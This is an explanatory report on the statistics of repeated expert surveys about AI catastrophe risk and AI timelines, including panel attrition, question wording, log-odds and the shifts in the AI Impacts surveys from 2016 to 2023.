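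The meaning of a rating can also change over time. A researcher may call the risk "moderate" in both years because her idea of a moderate risk has risen along with the danger. A probability has a fixed meaning, but people tend to round to multiples of 5 or 10, and some say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Rounding may be one reason the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in the surveys by Grace and colleagues, since a researcher who moved from 4% to 6% could have answered 5% both times.

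Very small probabilities are the hardest to measure. In an earlier study described by Grace and colleagues, the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the organisers asked. The estimates were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they have more training with numbers. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers say 5% only because they have not thought about how large 5% is.

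### Turning many answers into one number

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe in two waves:

- First wave: 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 9%, 25% and 60%.
- Second wave: 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 12%, 20% and 30%.

The same experts also say whether AI will be good or bad overall. In the first wave, seven say good and three say bad. In the second, four say good, none say bad and six say neither.

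| Scoring rule | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance of catastrophe | 12% | 9% |
| Median chance of catastrophe | 5% | 5% |
| Share who put the chance at 10% or more | 20% | 40% |
| Net balance of "good" over "bad" | +40 | +40 |

A newspaper could use these results to report that fear of catastrophe has fallen, stayed the same or doubled. The mean fell because the two most worried experts lowered their estimates by a total of 35 points. The share at 10% or more rose because two others went from just below 10% to 10% and 12%. With a threshold of 25%, the share would have fallen from 20% to 10%. Organisers should therefore choose their threshold before they see the answers.

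The net balance did not change, even though most experts with an opinion on AI's overall effect in the second wave were optimists and no pessimists remained. A balance of +40 can come from a divided group or a mostly undecided one, so organisers should publish the percentages behind it.

### Why 1% to 2% is a bigger change than 50% to 51%

An expert who raises her estimate from 1% to 2% has doubled it, and would need much stronger evidence to justify the change than one who goes from 50% to 51%, even though both estimates rose by one percentage point.

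The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, so a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. When a person learns something new, they should multiply the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Going from 1% to 2% multiplies the odds by 2.02, while going from 50% to 51% multiplies them by only 1.04, so the first change requires stronger evidence.

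Taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition, so equal steps on the scale require equally strong evidence. In natural log-odds, moving from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.70, almost 18 times as large as the step of 0.04 from 50% to 51%.

Log-odds are useful for measuring how much people changed their minds, but percentage points are better for measuring how much harm they expect. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, each extra percentage point adds 10,000 expected deaths, wherever it falls on the scale. The choice also affects group averages. If the organiser averages the ten experts' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability, the group's estimate falls only from 6.0% to 5.4%, instead of from 12% to 9%. Log-odds also cannot be used for answers of 0% or 100%, because they would be infinite.

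### Turning dates into a forecast curve

An expert asked about timing cannot give a separate probability for every future year, so Grace and colleagues asked for three points. A researcher might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of existing within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years.

They then fitted a gamma distribution to each researcher's points. This gives a smooth curve for the probability F(t) that HLMI exists within t years, which starts at zero and rises towards 100%:

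F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹e^(−x/θ) dx

Here k controls the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. The gamma function, Γ(k), helps scale the curve so that it approaches 100%. A computer searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. The curve usually cannot pass through all three exactly, because the computer has only two numbers to adjust.

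Grace and colleagues combined the curves by taking the mean of all the researchers' probabilities at each date. The combined curve can reach 50% much earlier than the average of the dates at which the individual curves do. Suppose one expert's curve reaches 50% after 10 years and another's after 100 years, and both are the simplest kind of gamma curve, with k = 1. After 26 years, the first expert's probability is 83.5% and the second's is 16.5%, so the combined curve is at 50%. The average of the two experts' dates is 55 years.

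The pooled date is also more sensitive to some changes of mind than to others. If the slower expert's forecast changed from 100 years to 200, the pooled date would be only about 6 years later.

A wide pooled curve can mean that individual experts are unsure, or that they are confident but disagree. In the forecasts analysed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation. If a pooled curve narrows, an evaluator should check the individual answers to see whether experts became more certain or came to agree.

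A gamma curve also cannot represent the view that HLMI will never exist. In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent gave, but in 2023 they replaced it with 100 million years. The change probably had little effect on the pooled date, which is not very sensitive to the slowest forecasts. Still, survey organisers who change how they score an answer should rescore the earlier wave before comparing the two.

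### How wording changes the forecast

Changing the wording of the question doubled the 2023 forecast for HLMI, from 17 years away to 34. Grace and colleagues got 17 years when they asked for the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and 34 when they asked for the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. They assigned the two wordings at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

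If the organisers had asked only for years in one wave and only for probabilities in the next, HLMI could have seemed 17 years further away without anyone changing their mind. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace explains that the organisers keep every version of a question in later waves and use almost identical wording each time. The HLMI question asked about 40 years, while other timing questions asked about 50. This was a mistake, but the organisers left the HLMI question unchanged so that they could compare it with earlier surveys.

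Researchers' forecasts differed even more when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, the pooled forecast gave an even chance of HLMI, which covers all tasks, by 2047, and an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation by 2116. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap of about 70 years. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, researchers also had to consider several specific jobs and name one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases.

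Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which both asked the two questions, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Wording can therefore affect the size of a change as well as the forecast itself, which weakens the argument that experts' errors will cancel out when an evaluator compares two waves.

Wording mattered less for questions about extinction. In 2023, 47% of researchers asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave it at least a 10% chance. When the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI, the figure was 51%. The second figure should not be higher, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster with any cause. However, the two groups were different random samples, and a 4-point gap could easily be due to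 chance.

### The dispute over LEAP's progress scenarios

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first LEAP report, which included three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, it would be a useful assistant. The report originally stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

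But instead of that probability, the survey had asked for the percentage of LEAP's panelists who would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made by then. Critics pointed out that this is a forecast of a vote. A prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it does not. The share she should expect is:

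0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The institute scored answers by their squared error, which rewards this kind of average. But if she gave the most likely share, she would answer 10%, and if she misread the question as asking for her own probability, she would answer 20%. A forecaster might well misread it, because the scenario descriptions took up several pages. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted to making this mistake.

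Members of the institute's team defended the question's design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct forecast would be hard to score, while a vote gives a definite answer. They added that the question was one of many and that the report's main findings did not depend on it. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the answers probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The institute accepted the correction and now states in the report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to make clear that panelists would choose the closest match among three scenarios, since actual progress might be slower than the slow one or faster than the rapid one.

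The correction matters when comparing this result with a later wave. If the expert still gives rapid progress a 20% chance but now thinks 30% of panelists would choose it by mistake, her answer should rise from 26% to 42%. An evaluator might conclude that she expects faster progress, when she has only lost confidence in her colleagues. If a later wave asked for the probability directly, the evaluator could not compare the answers with the 23%.

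One critic suggested asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario as well as their forecast of the vote. The institute could then score the forecasts in 2030, and an evaluator could track the probabilities from wave to wave.

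## Who answers, and how to tell real change from noise

Suppose the researchers in a field put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average. Over two years, 40% of them leave, and newcomers who average 10% take their places. If the people who left had typical views and nobody changes their mind, the average falls to 16%:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%

If a safety law took effect during those two years, it would seem to have reassured researchers, even though none of them became less worried.

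A fast-growing field can produce the same result without losing anyone. If 600 researchers average 20% and 400 newcomers average 10%, the whole field averages 16%. Newcomers can even hide growing worry among the original 600. If that group's average rises to 25%, the average for all 1,000 is 19%, still below the original 20%.

The 16% correctly describes what the field now thinks, and Hillygus and Snell (2015) note in *Longitudinal Surveys* that a repeated cross-section can capture new entrants better than a panel. But it is a mistake to read the fall as experts changing their minds. The same problem arises with public opinion, such as US support for legalising marijuana, which rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% within ten years. People may have changed their minds, or a more approving generation may have replaced an older one, as Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) point out in *The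 promises and pitfalls of using panel data*.

Even a panel can have this problem if different members answer each time. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey of professional forecasters. In February 2008, the bank announced that forecasters expected growth of 0.7% for the current quarter, down from 2.2% three months earlier. Fifty forecasters had answered the new survey and 48 the previous one, but only 42 had answered both. Some of the fall could have come from this change in respondents, if the six who answered only the earlier survey were more optimistic than the eight who answered only the new one.

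The overlap was smaller over a full year. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of 43 or 44 forecasters answered at least one of two surveys held a year apart, and only about 25 answered both. Forecasters who expected high inflation in one survey tended to expect it in others too, so losing one of them could move the average. Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individuals, or at least comparing the same group of people each time. That can be hard to do. In 2004, the survey's staff considered tracking only the forecasters who had answered every survey since 1999, but there were none.

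It is less clear how much newcomers differ from regulars. In *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, Clements (2021) found that joiners and leavers in the same survey gave less accurate probabilities than regulars for inflation, but not for economic growth. Some of the differences disappeared after Clements allowed for lasting differences between individuals. Clements measured accuracy, though, and two groups can be equally accurate while one is consistently more pessimistic.

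### How precisely each design measures a change

Even if the field stays the same, two random samples from it will have slightly different averages. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are. For a change between two separate samples, it is:

σ√(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each sample, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their answers vary. If the same n people answer both times, the standard error is:

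σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

The new term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's two answers. It is 1 if the first answer perfectly predicts the second, and 0 if the first doesn't help predict the second. A panel is more precise when ρ is above zero because an unusually worried person raises the average in both waves. Most of that effect cancels out when the organiser subtracts one average from the other.

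Suppose σ is 25 percentage points, n is 500 and ρ is 0.7. The standard error is about 1.6 points for separate samples and 0.9 for a panel. By convention, a change is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The threshold is about 1.96 standard errors, or 3.1 points for separate samples and 1.7 for a panel. Separate samples would need about 1,670 people in each wave to match the panel's precision.

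A survey that replaces half of its respondents falls in between, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the organiser can't link people's anonymous answers between surveys, nobody can calculate ρ, so an evaluator may have to assume the larger margin of error even if most of the same people answered both times.

A panel is worse for estimating a total or an average across several waves. García-Luengo and Oña-Casado (2011) recommend using the same sample to estimate a change, but a new one each time to estimate a total. If 500 people answer twice, any unusual views among them count twice. In the example, the average over both waves has a standard error of about 1.0 points for the panel and 0.8 for separate samples.

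The formulas also show how many people a panel can lose before it becomes less precise than separate samples. With ρ at 0.7, 150 people who answer both times give as precise a measure of change as two separate samples of 500 each. But this assumes that the 150 are a random sample of the original panel, and people rarely drop out of surveys at random.

### The first survey to recontact AI forecasters

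In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues used both designs. In 2019, they wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered a 2016 survey by Grace and others, and to 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. To their knowledge, nobody had previously recontacted the respondents to an AI forecasting survey.

| | Recontacted researchers | Newly contacted researchers |
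|---|---|---|
| Contacted in 2019 | 352 | 2,652 |
| Replied | 84 (24%) | 524 (20%) |
| Included in the HLMI forecast | 49 | 289 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI, 2016 survey | 2062 | 2058 (all 2016 respondents) |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI, 2019 survey | 2076 | 2060 |

Among the newly contacted researchers, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions. Zhang and colleagues also excluded two who typed unintelligible text instead of numbers and 12 whose probabilities did not rise for later dates, as the chance that something has already happened should. The 49 recontacted researchers were those whose forecasts they could match and who had seen the same version of the question both times.

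The matched respondents pushed their forecast back by 14 years, while the separate samples differed by only two years. Neither difference was statistically significant. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two versions of the question separately, matched respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years had changed their forecasts significantly (p = 0.03), but those who gave years for fixed probabilities had not (p = 0.86). The first result is weak evidence, because two independent tests have a 6% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower even if nobody has changed their mind.

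The lack of significance is not strong evidence of stable views either, because a survey of 49 people can reliably detect only a large change. If they had estimated the chance of a catastrophe, with the same σ and ρ as in the earlier example, the standard error would have been 2.8 points, larger than for two separate samples of 500.

The two-year difference between the separate samples is also hard to interpret because the definition of the milestone changed. The recontacted researchers saw the 2016 definition, which covers every task. The new sample forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This milestone sounds easier to reach, so researchers with the same views as in 2016 should have given an earlier date. The new sample gave a slightly later one, so it may have been more sceptical about progress than the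 two-year difference suggests.

In 2016, the 49 had forecast 2062, four years later than the forecast for everyone who answered that year. Comparing their 2019 forecast with the full 2016 result would therefore give a change of 18 years, four of them due only to who replied.

One possible reason is where they studied. Among the people Zhang and colleagues recontacted, 29% of those who did not reply had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. In both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America. However, the difference in reply rates was not significant after accounting for other characteristics, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the 2019 link between region and forecasts would not be significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested.

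### Who drops out

Attrition, the loss of panel members between waves, can be severe even over a short period. Hillygus and Snell report that a US election panel lost 36% of its respondents in less than a year of monthly interviews. Fewer than a quarter of the panel-data studies in one review discussed attrition.

People who care about a survey's topic are more likely to keep taking part. In *The Politics of Survey Participation*, Thornton and Dejesus Lina (2026) examined two four-year panels and US election surveys from 1980 to 2016 in which organisers interviewed the same people before and after each election. People who were more interested in the campaign were more likely to answer again. After controlling for other factors, strong partisans and people with a much warmer view of one party than the other were not more likely to do so. People with extreme positions on issues were, if anything,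 slightly less likely to return after an election.

This is reassuring for surveys of polarisation, but perhaps less so for surveys of AI risk, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about the risk were more worried. If those researchers are also more likely to stay in a panel, the remaining members will be more worried than the field as a whole.

Comparing only people who answered both surveys prevents changes in who responds from moving the average. But the people who stayed may have changed their minds differently from those who left. Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models*, give the example of a household income survey. A family whose main earner loses their job is more likely to move house, and the organisers may lose contact with them. The survey then misses families whose income fell, so its estimate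 of average income growth is too high.

Something similar could happen with AI risk. Suppose 1,000 researchers rate the risk, and 400 of them call it high. A year later, 120 of the other 600 now see it as high and 80 of the original 400 no longer do, so the true number is 440. Those who now see the risk as high are more interested in the survey, so 80% of them answer again, compared with 40% of everyone else.

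| Who the organiser counts | High risk, first wave | High risk, second wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 researchers | 40% | 44% | +4 points |
| Those who answered both times | 50% | 61% | +11 points |
| The same people, weighted to match the first wave | 40% | 56% | +16 points |
| The same people, adjusted with a refreshment sample | 40% | 44% | +4 points |

Weighting means counting some answers more heavily to make up for people who are missing. In the third row, the organiser gives extra weight to people who did not call the risk high in the first wave, because too few of them came back. This corrects the starting figure but makes the estimated change less accurate, because people in that group who had become worried were more likely to come back, and their answers now count for more.

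Weighting corrects for dropout if the chance of dropping out depends only on things the organiser already knows, such as a person's first answer or where they work, but not if it also depends on the answer the person would have given in the second wave. Hillygus and Snell cite research suggesting that weights based only on demographics are probably inadequate, and note that weighting can also make estimates less precise.

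### What a refreshment sample can repair

A refreshment sample is a new random sample that answers the same questions at the same time as the returning panel members. In the example, it would show that 44% of researchers now call the risk high. Subtracting the original 40% gives the correct net change, a rise of 4 percentage points.

The organiser can find out how many people moved in each direction by combining the refreshment sample with the panel. Franguridi and colleagues do this with a method called raking. It starts with a table of the matched respondents, with their first answers in the rows and their second in the columns. The organiser scales the rows so that their totals match the full first wave, then scales the columns to match the refreshment sample. Scaling the columns usually changes the row totals, so the organiser repeats both steps until all the totals match. In the example,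 this recovers the 120 researchers who became more worried and the 80 who became less worried.

The method assumes that each of a person's two answers can affect their chance of staying in the survey, but that their combination has no extra effect. This would be wrong if people dropped out because they had changed their minds. For example, a researcher who publicly warned of catastrophe last year and now has doubts might prefer not to be asked again. Without some assumption of this kind, many different patterns of change would fit the same totals.

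A refreshment sample also can't correct for people who never answer surveys. Zhang and colleagues got an even lower response rate from new researchers than from those they recontacted. If busy or sceptical researchers ignore the original survey, they will probably ignore the refreshment survey too.

In a growing field, the organiser must also decide whom the new sample should represent. The organiser should draw it from the first wave's list of researchers to correct for attrition, but from a current list that includes newcomers to find out what the field thinks now. Using a current list to correct for attrition will mix newcomers' views with changes of mind among members who dropped out.

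### How answering a survey can change later answers

Taking part in a panel survey may itself change people's later answers, an effect called panel conditioning. For example, a researcher asked to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe might read about the subject afterwards and give a different answer next time. The evidence suggests that the effect varies a lot with the type of question.

Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, tested for panel conditioning in the Pew Research Center's panel of US adults. After a survey about news in November 2019, they randomly chose 1,000 members to get no more questions on the subject for 11 months, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In August 2020, both groups and a group of new recruits answered some of the original questions.

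In the frequently surveyed group, 50% said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those surveyed less often. This is the opposite of what we would expect if repeated questions had made people more interested in the news. Amaya and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people become more honest as they learn to trust the organisers, though they say boredom or haste could also explain it. They found no sign that the panel had changed members' party loyalties or whether they voted. A separate comparison of people who had joined at different times suggested that members were slightly more likely to register to vote soon after joining.

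Numerical forecasts seem more vulnerable. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, studied a survey in which US households forecast inflation every month for up to a year. People's forecasts were 2.6 percentage points lower in their twelfth survey than in their first, and the range of inflation rates they considered likely was 34% narrower. Most of the fall in forecasts came in the first two months. To make sure attrition wasn't responsible, they looked only at people who completed all twelve surveys, and they found similar effects in other groups.

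These changes made the forecasts more accurate, because households usually overestimate inflation. But the changes also made experienced members less representative of the public. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, new members expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while those who had taken the survey before expected 2.4%.

AI researchers may be affected less. In Kim and Binder's study, people with more education and higher incomes changed their forecasts less, and people who were very uncertain at first changed them more. A researcher who has studied AI for ten years may have a settled view of next year's progress but may never have estimated the chance of human extinction, and could be as unsure of it as most households are of inflation.

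If an organiser starts a panel just before a law takes effect, members will make their largest survey-driven changes just after it does, and an evaluator could mistake these for effects of the law. Running two or three waves beforehand would let most of these changes happen before the law takes effect. Leaving more time between waves may also help, since conditioning seems to be more common when surveys are a month or less apart. Organisers can check for conditioning by comparing experienced members with new ones, but Hillygus and Snell warn that this can't easily separate it from attrition, because experienced members have learned from the survey and are also the kind of people who don't drop out.

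### How noisy one person's answer is

Test–retest reliability, r, is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions when their real views have stayed the same. It differs slightly from ρ, which is usually lower because some people's real views change more than others'.

Suppose r is 0.7 and the standard deviation of the experts' answers is again 25 points. To be 95% confident that one expert has changed their mind, an evaluator needs to see a difference larger than:

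1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r)) = 1.96 × 25 × √0.6 ≈ 38 points

This is the reliable change threshold. An expert who goes from 10% to 40% has not passed it. An expert who starts at 20% can't pass it by becoming more optimistic, even if their estimate falls to zero.

The threshold assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy, which is unlikely for probabilities. Someone who says 1% every year and then says 30% has almost certainly changed their mind, while someone who varies between 40% and 70% may not have. Using log-odds could help, as could estimating the noise separately for people who give high and low answers. But a large change could still be noise. Some of LEAP's matched respondents whose ratings moved by more than one level, for example, may have held the same view throughout.

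Noise also makes extreme answers drift towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. People who give very high estimates include some whose real view is lower but who happened to answer high that day. Next time, their answers will probably be closer to their real views. If nobody's real view changes, the expected second answer is:

mean + r × (first answer − mean)

If the group's mean is 20% and r is 0.7, experts who first said 60% should say 48% on average the next time, and those who first said 5% should say about 10%. The group's mean stays the same because the falls among the most worried experts offset the rises among the least worried. But an evaluator who follows only the most worried experts will see a 12-point fall and may credit it to a law passed in between.

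To estimate r, an organiser could ask some experts the same question again after a couple of weeks with little news. If they remember their first answers and repeat them, r will look too high. The organiser could also estimate r by running three or more waves of the survey, since a real change is more likely than random noise to persist from one wave to the next.

### Why a group can change when no individual clearly has

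Suppose 500 experts each lower their real estimate by 3 points. That is far below the 38-point threshold for a single expert. But noise is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it, so most of it cancels out when the organiser averages 500 answers. The standard error of the average change is only 0.9 points, so a 3-point fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the organiser instead surveyed two separate samples of 500, the same fall would narrowly miss statistical significance.

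All 500 experts became slightly less worried, but looking for individuals who changed would give a confusing picture. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 18 experts would appear to have become reliably less worried and about 9 reliably more worried.

The reverse problem is that an average says little about how many people changed. Keskintürk and colleagues break the average change into three parts and multiply them:

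average change = rate × strength × direction

The rate is the share of experts who changed their estimates, the strength is how far they moved on average, and the direction is the share of changers who went up minus the share who went down. A 3-point fall in the average estimate could mean that everyone's estimate fell by 3 points, that a tenth of the experts lowered theirs by 30, or that 40% moved by 15, with three-quarters of them going down and a quarter up.

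Keskintürk and colleagues tested whether panel data could tell such possibilities apart. They ran a million simulations with different rates, strengths and directions of change, and kept those that closely resembled Americans' answers about marijuana in 2006, 2008 and 2010. In most of the 911 simulations that fitted best, opinion moved towards legalisation, but they varied in whether many people changed slightly or a few changed a lot.

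Identifying which people had changed was harder still. Keskintürk and colleagues tested their method on simulated data based on three political issues, where they knew who had really changed, and it correctly identified only 36% to 61% of those people. It did best on spending on immigration control, where they had 17 rounds of answers instead of three. They used yes-or-no questions, and probabilities contain more information, so the method might work better on a panel of AI experts who give probabilities. But an evaluator should be more confident that a group's outlook has changed than that any particular member's has.

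Averaging reduces only random noise. If a survey mostly reaches people who are unusually worried, a larger sample will measure their views more precisely but will be no more representative.

### What repeating a survey of AI safety leaders could show

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They also estimated when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033.

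The median risk was five times the 5% that AI researchers gave for extremely bad outcomes in the surveys by Grace and colleagues. The questions differed, but selection probably explains much of the gap. People rarely spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, and the organisers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people already concerned.

If the organisers repeated the survey in 2027, only a large change could be told apart from noise. The standard deviation in 2026 was 24 points, so if 59 new people answered, the mean would have to change by about 9 points to be statistically significant. If the same 59 people answered again, and the correlation between their 2026 and 2027 answers (ρ) was 0.7, it would have to change by about 5 points.

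Selection would be a bigger problem. Suppose a new law convinces a fifth of the group that the risk is only 1%. They move on to other work and stop attending, and people as worried as the remaining attendees take their places. The 2027 survey would again report a mean of 34%. If the organisers had surveyed the original 59 again instead, the mean would have fallen to about 27%. A survey of attendees is therefore likely to miss some of the people a law reassures most.

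The event could also affect the answers. The organisers circulated an agenda and a collection of memos before the summit, and some people read them before taking the survey. One critic complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, and that several widely read memos had promoted work on the risk of humans using AI to seize power. In the survey, 73% of respondents wanted the field to devote more resources to that risk. An organiser of the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had determined which memos were most prominent. Both could be right, but if the 2027 memos covered a different risk, nobody could be sure whether the memos had caused any change in priorities.

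The organisers could avoid some of these problems by contacting the same 59 people every year, whether or not they still attend, and surveying them before sending out any reading. This would show whether a law had reassured people who were already worried, but not how it had affected the views of AI researchers in general. They should also follow the whole group, including the least worried. Nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or higher. If r is 0.7, we should expect someone who said 80% in 2026 to say about 66% the next time, even if no government acts.

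## How AI researchers' views moved between surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers largely the same questions since 2016. Its results could be used to argue that researchers have become more optimistic, more pessimistic or neither. The 2023 survey closed six days before the US president signed an executive order on AI, so it can't show how views changed after the order.

### Who answered, and what stayed the same

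The 2016 survey drew on researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and had 352 respondents. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at those conferences the year before, while another survey used the other half. Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 people answered, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023, the organisers invited everyone they could reach who had published the year before at those two conferences, at three others or in a leading journal. From 5 to 24 October, 2,778 people answered, or 15%.

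According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same in all three waves. The organisers made small corrections to some task descriptions after 2016 and added new questions in 2023. Most respondents see only some of the questions, so the sample for a single question can be small. In 2016, only 97 people answered the question about full automation of labour, AI Impacts' term for the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

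Adding four venues could have changed the results without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences, 58% of the total, with those who had not. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months, and their dates for full automation of labour by about six years. Both gaps are small compared with the changes since 2022, which were 13 and 48 years.

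The organisers also checked for participation bias, which arises when people with certain opinions are more likely to reply. They offered $50 for taking part, and their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Neither gap is likely to have distorted the results much. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median chance of human extinction, 5%, and women, who expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, made up only about a tenth of respondents and of non-respondents. Grace adds that the median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI, and so had little reason to take part out of worry.

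These checks are reassuring about the level of concern in 2023, but less so about the change since 2022, because the organisers looked up non-respondents only in 2023.

### How the expected dates moved

The main results of the three waves were:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
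| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome: mean probability | – | 14% | 9% |
| Extremely bad outcome: share giving at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely bad outcome: median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely good outcome: median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

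The date for an even chance of HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months before the next survey. Grace and colleagues tested the second change among respondents who had given a number of years for each probability. After trimming the most extreme answers, they found statistically significant falls of 12.5 years in the average wait for an even chance of HLMI (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years, p = 0.0001) and 37.5 years in the equivalent wait for full automation of labour (13 to 62 years, p = 0.0052).

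Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both waves, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. When Grace and colleagues tested each task separately, seven changes were significant, all towards earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 32 tests.

Even those seven results are weaker than they look, because the tests compared how many years respondents expected to wait. Someone who predicted 2030 in both surveys would seem to have shortened their forecast by about a year. The surveys were fourteen months apart, and only one of the seven results, for writing a bestselling novel or story, had a confidence interval entirely above that. Subtracting fourteen months makes little difference to a 12-year change in the expected wait for HLMI.

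Researchers moved their forecast for when machines could do everything by more than a decade but, surprisingly, hardly changed their forecasts for particular tasks. The share who said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, so a growing sense that AI was speeding up probably doesn't explain the shift. Perhaps ChatGPT made general-purpose AI easier to imagine but gave researchers little new information about when machines would manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry.

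The longer record is also harder to describe as a steady move towards earlier dates. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and the 2023 respondents expected 15 of them later than the 2016 respondents had. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI was two years later than in 2016, although the date for a 50% chance was 14 years earlier. The date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Some of that swing is probably noise because the 2016 survey had so few respondents, and an evaluator should hesitate to attribute any single movement to a new policy.

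Small technical choices matter less, but they do affect the reported dates. Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then as 2060 after they changed their code and data cleaning. Their published paper gives the 2016 survey's date for full automation of labour as 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of the 2023 data, with open-source code that lets other researchers try their own methods of fitting curves to the answers.

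Comparing the 2016 and 2023 surveys also largely means comparing two generations of researchers. In 2023, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had started in 2018 or later.

### How the expected outcomes moved

Every respondent in 2022 and 2023 was supposed to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022, 559 people did so, and in 2023, 2,704 did. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% probability fell by 10 points between the two surveys. If we treat both groups as random samples, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 4.5 points.

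Almost a quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey dropped out before answering this question, compared with about 3% in 2023. If the people who dropped out in 2022 were less worried about AI than those who answered, the 48% figure was too high. But for all 738 respondents in 2022 to match the 38% found in 2023, only about 7% of those who dropped out could have given an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance or more. Dropout may explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it.

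A change in the mix of junior and senior researchers is also an unlikely explanation. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. If newcomers had entered the field between the two waves, they would probably have raised concern slightly.

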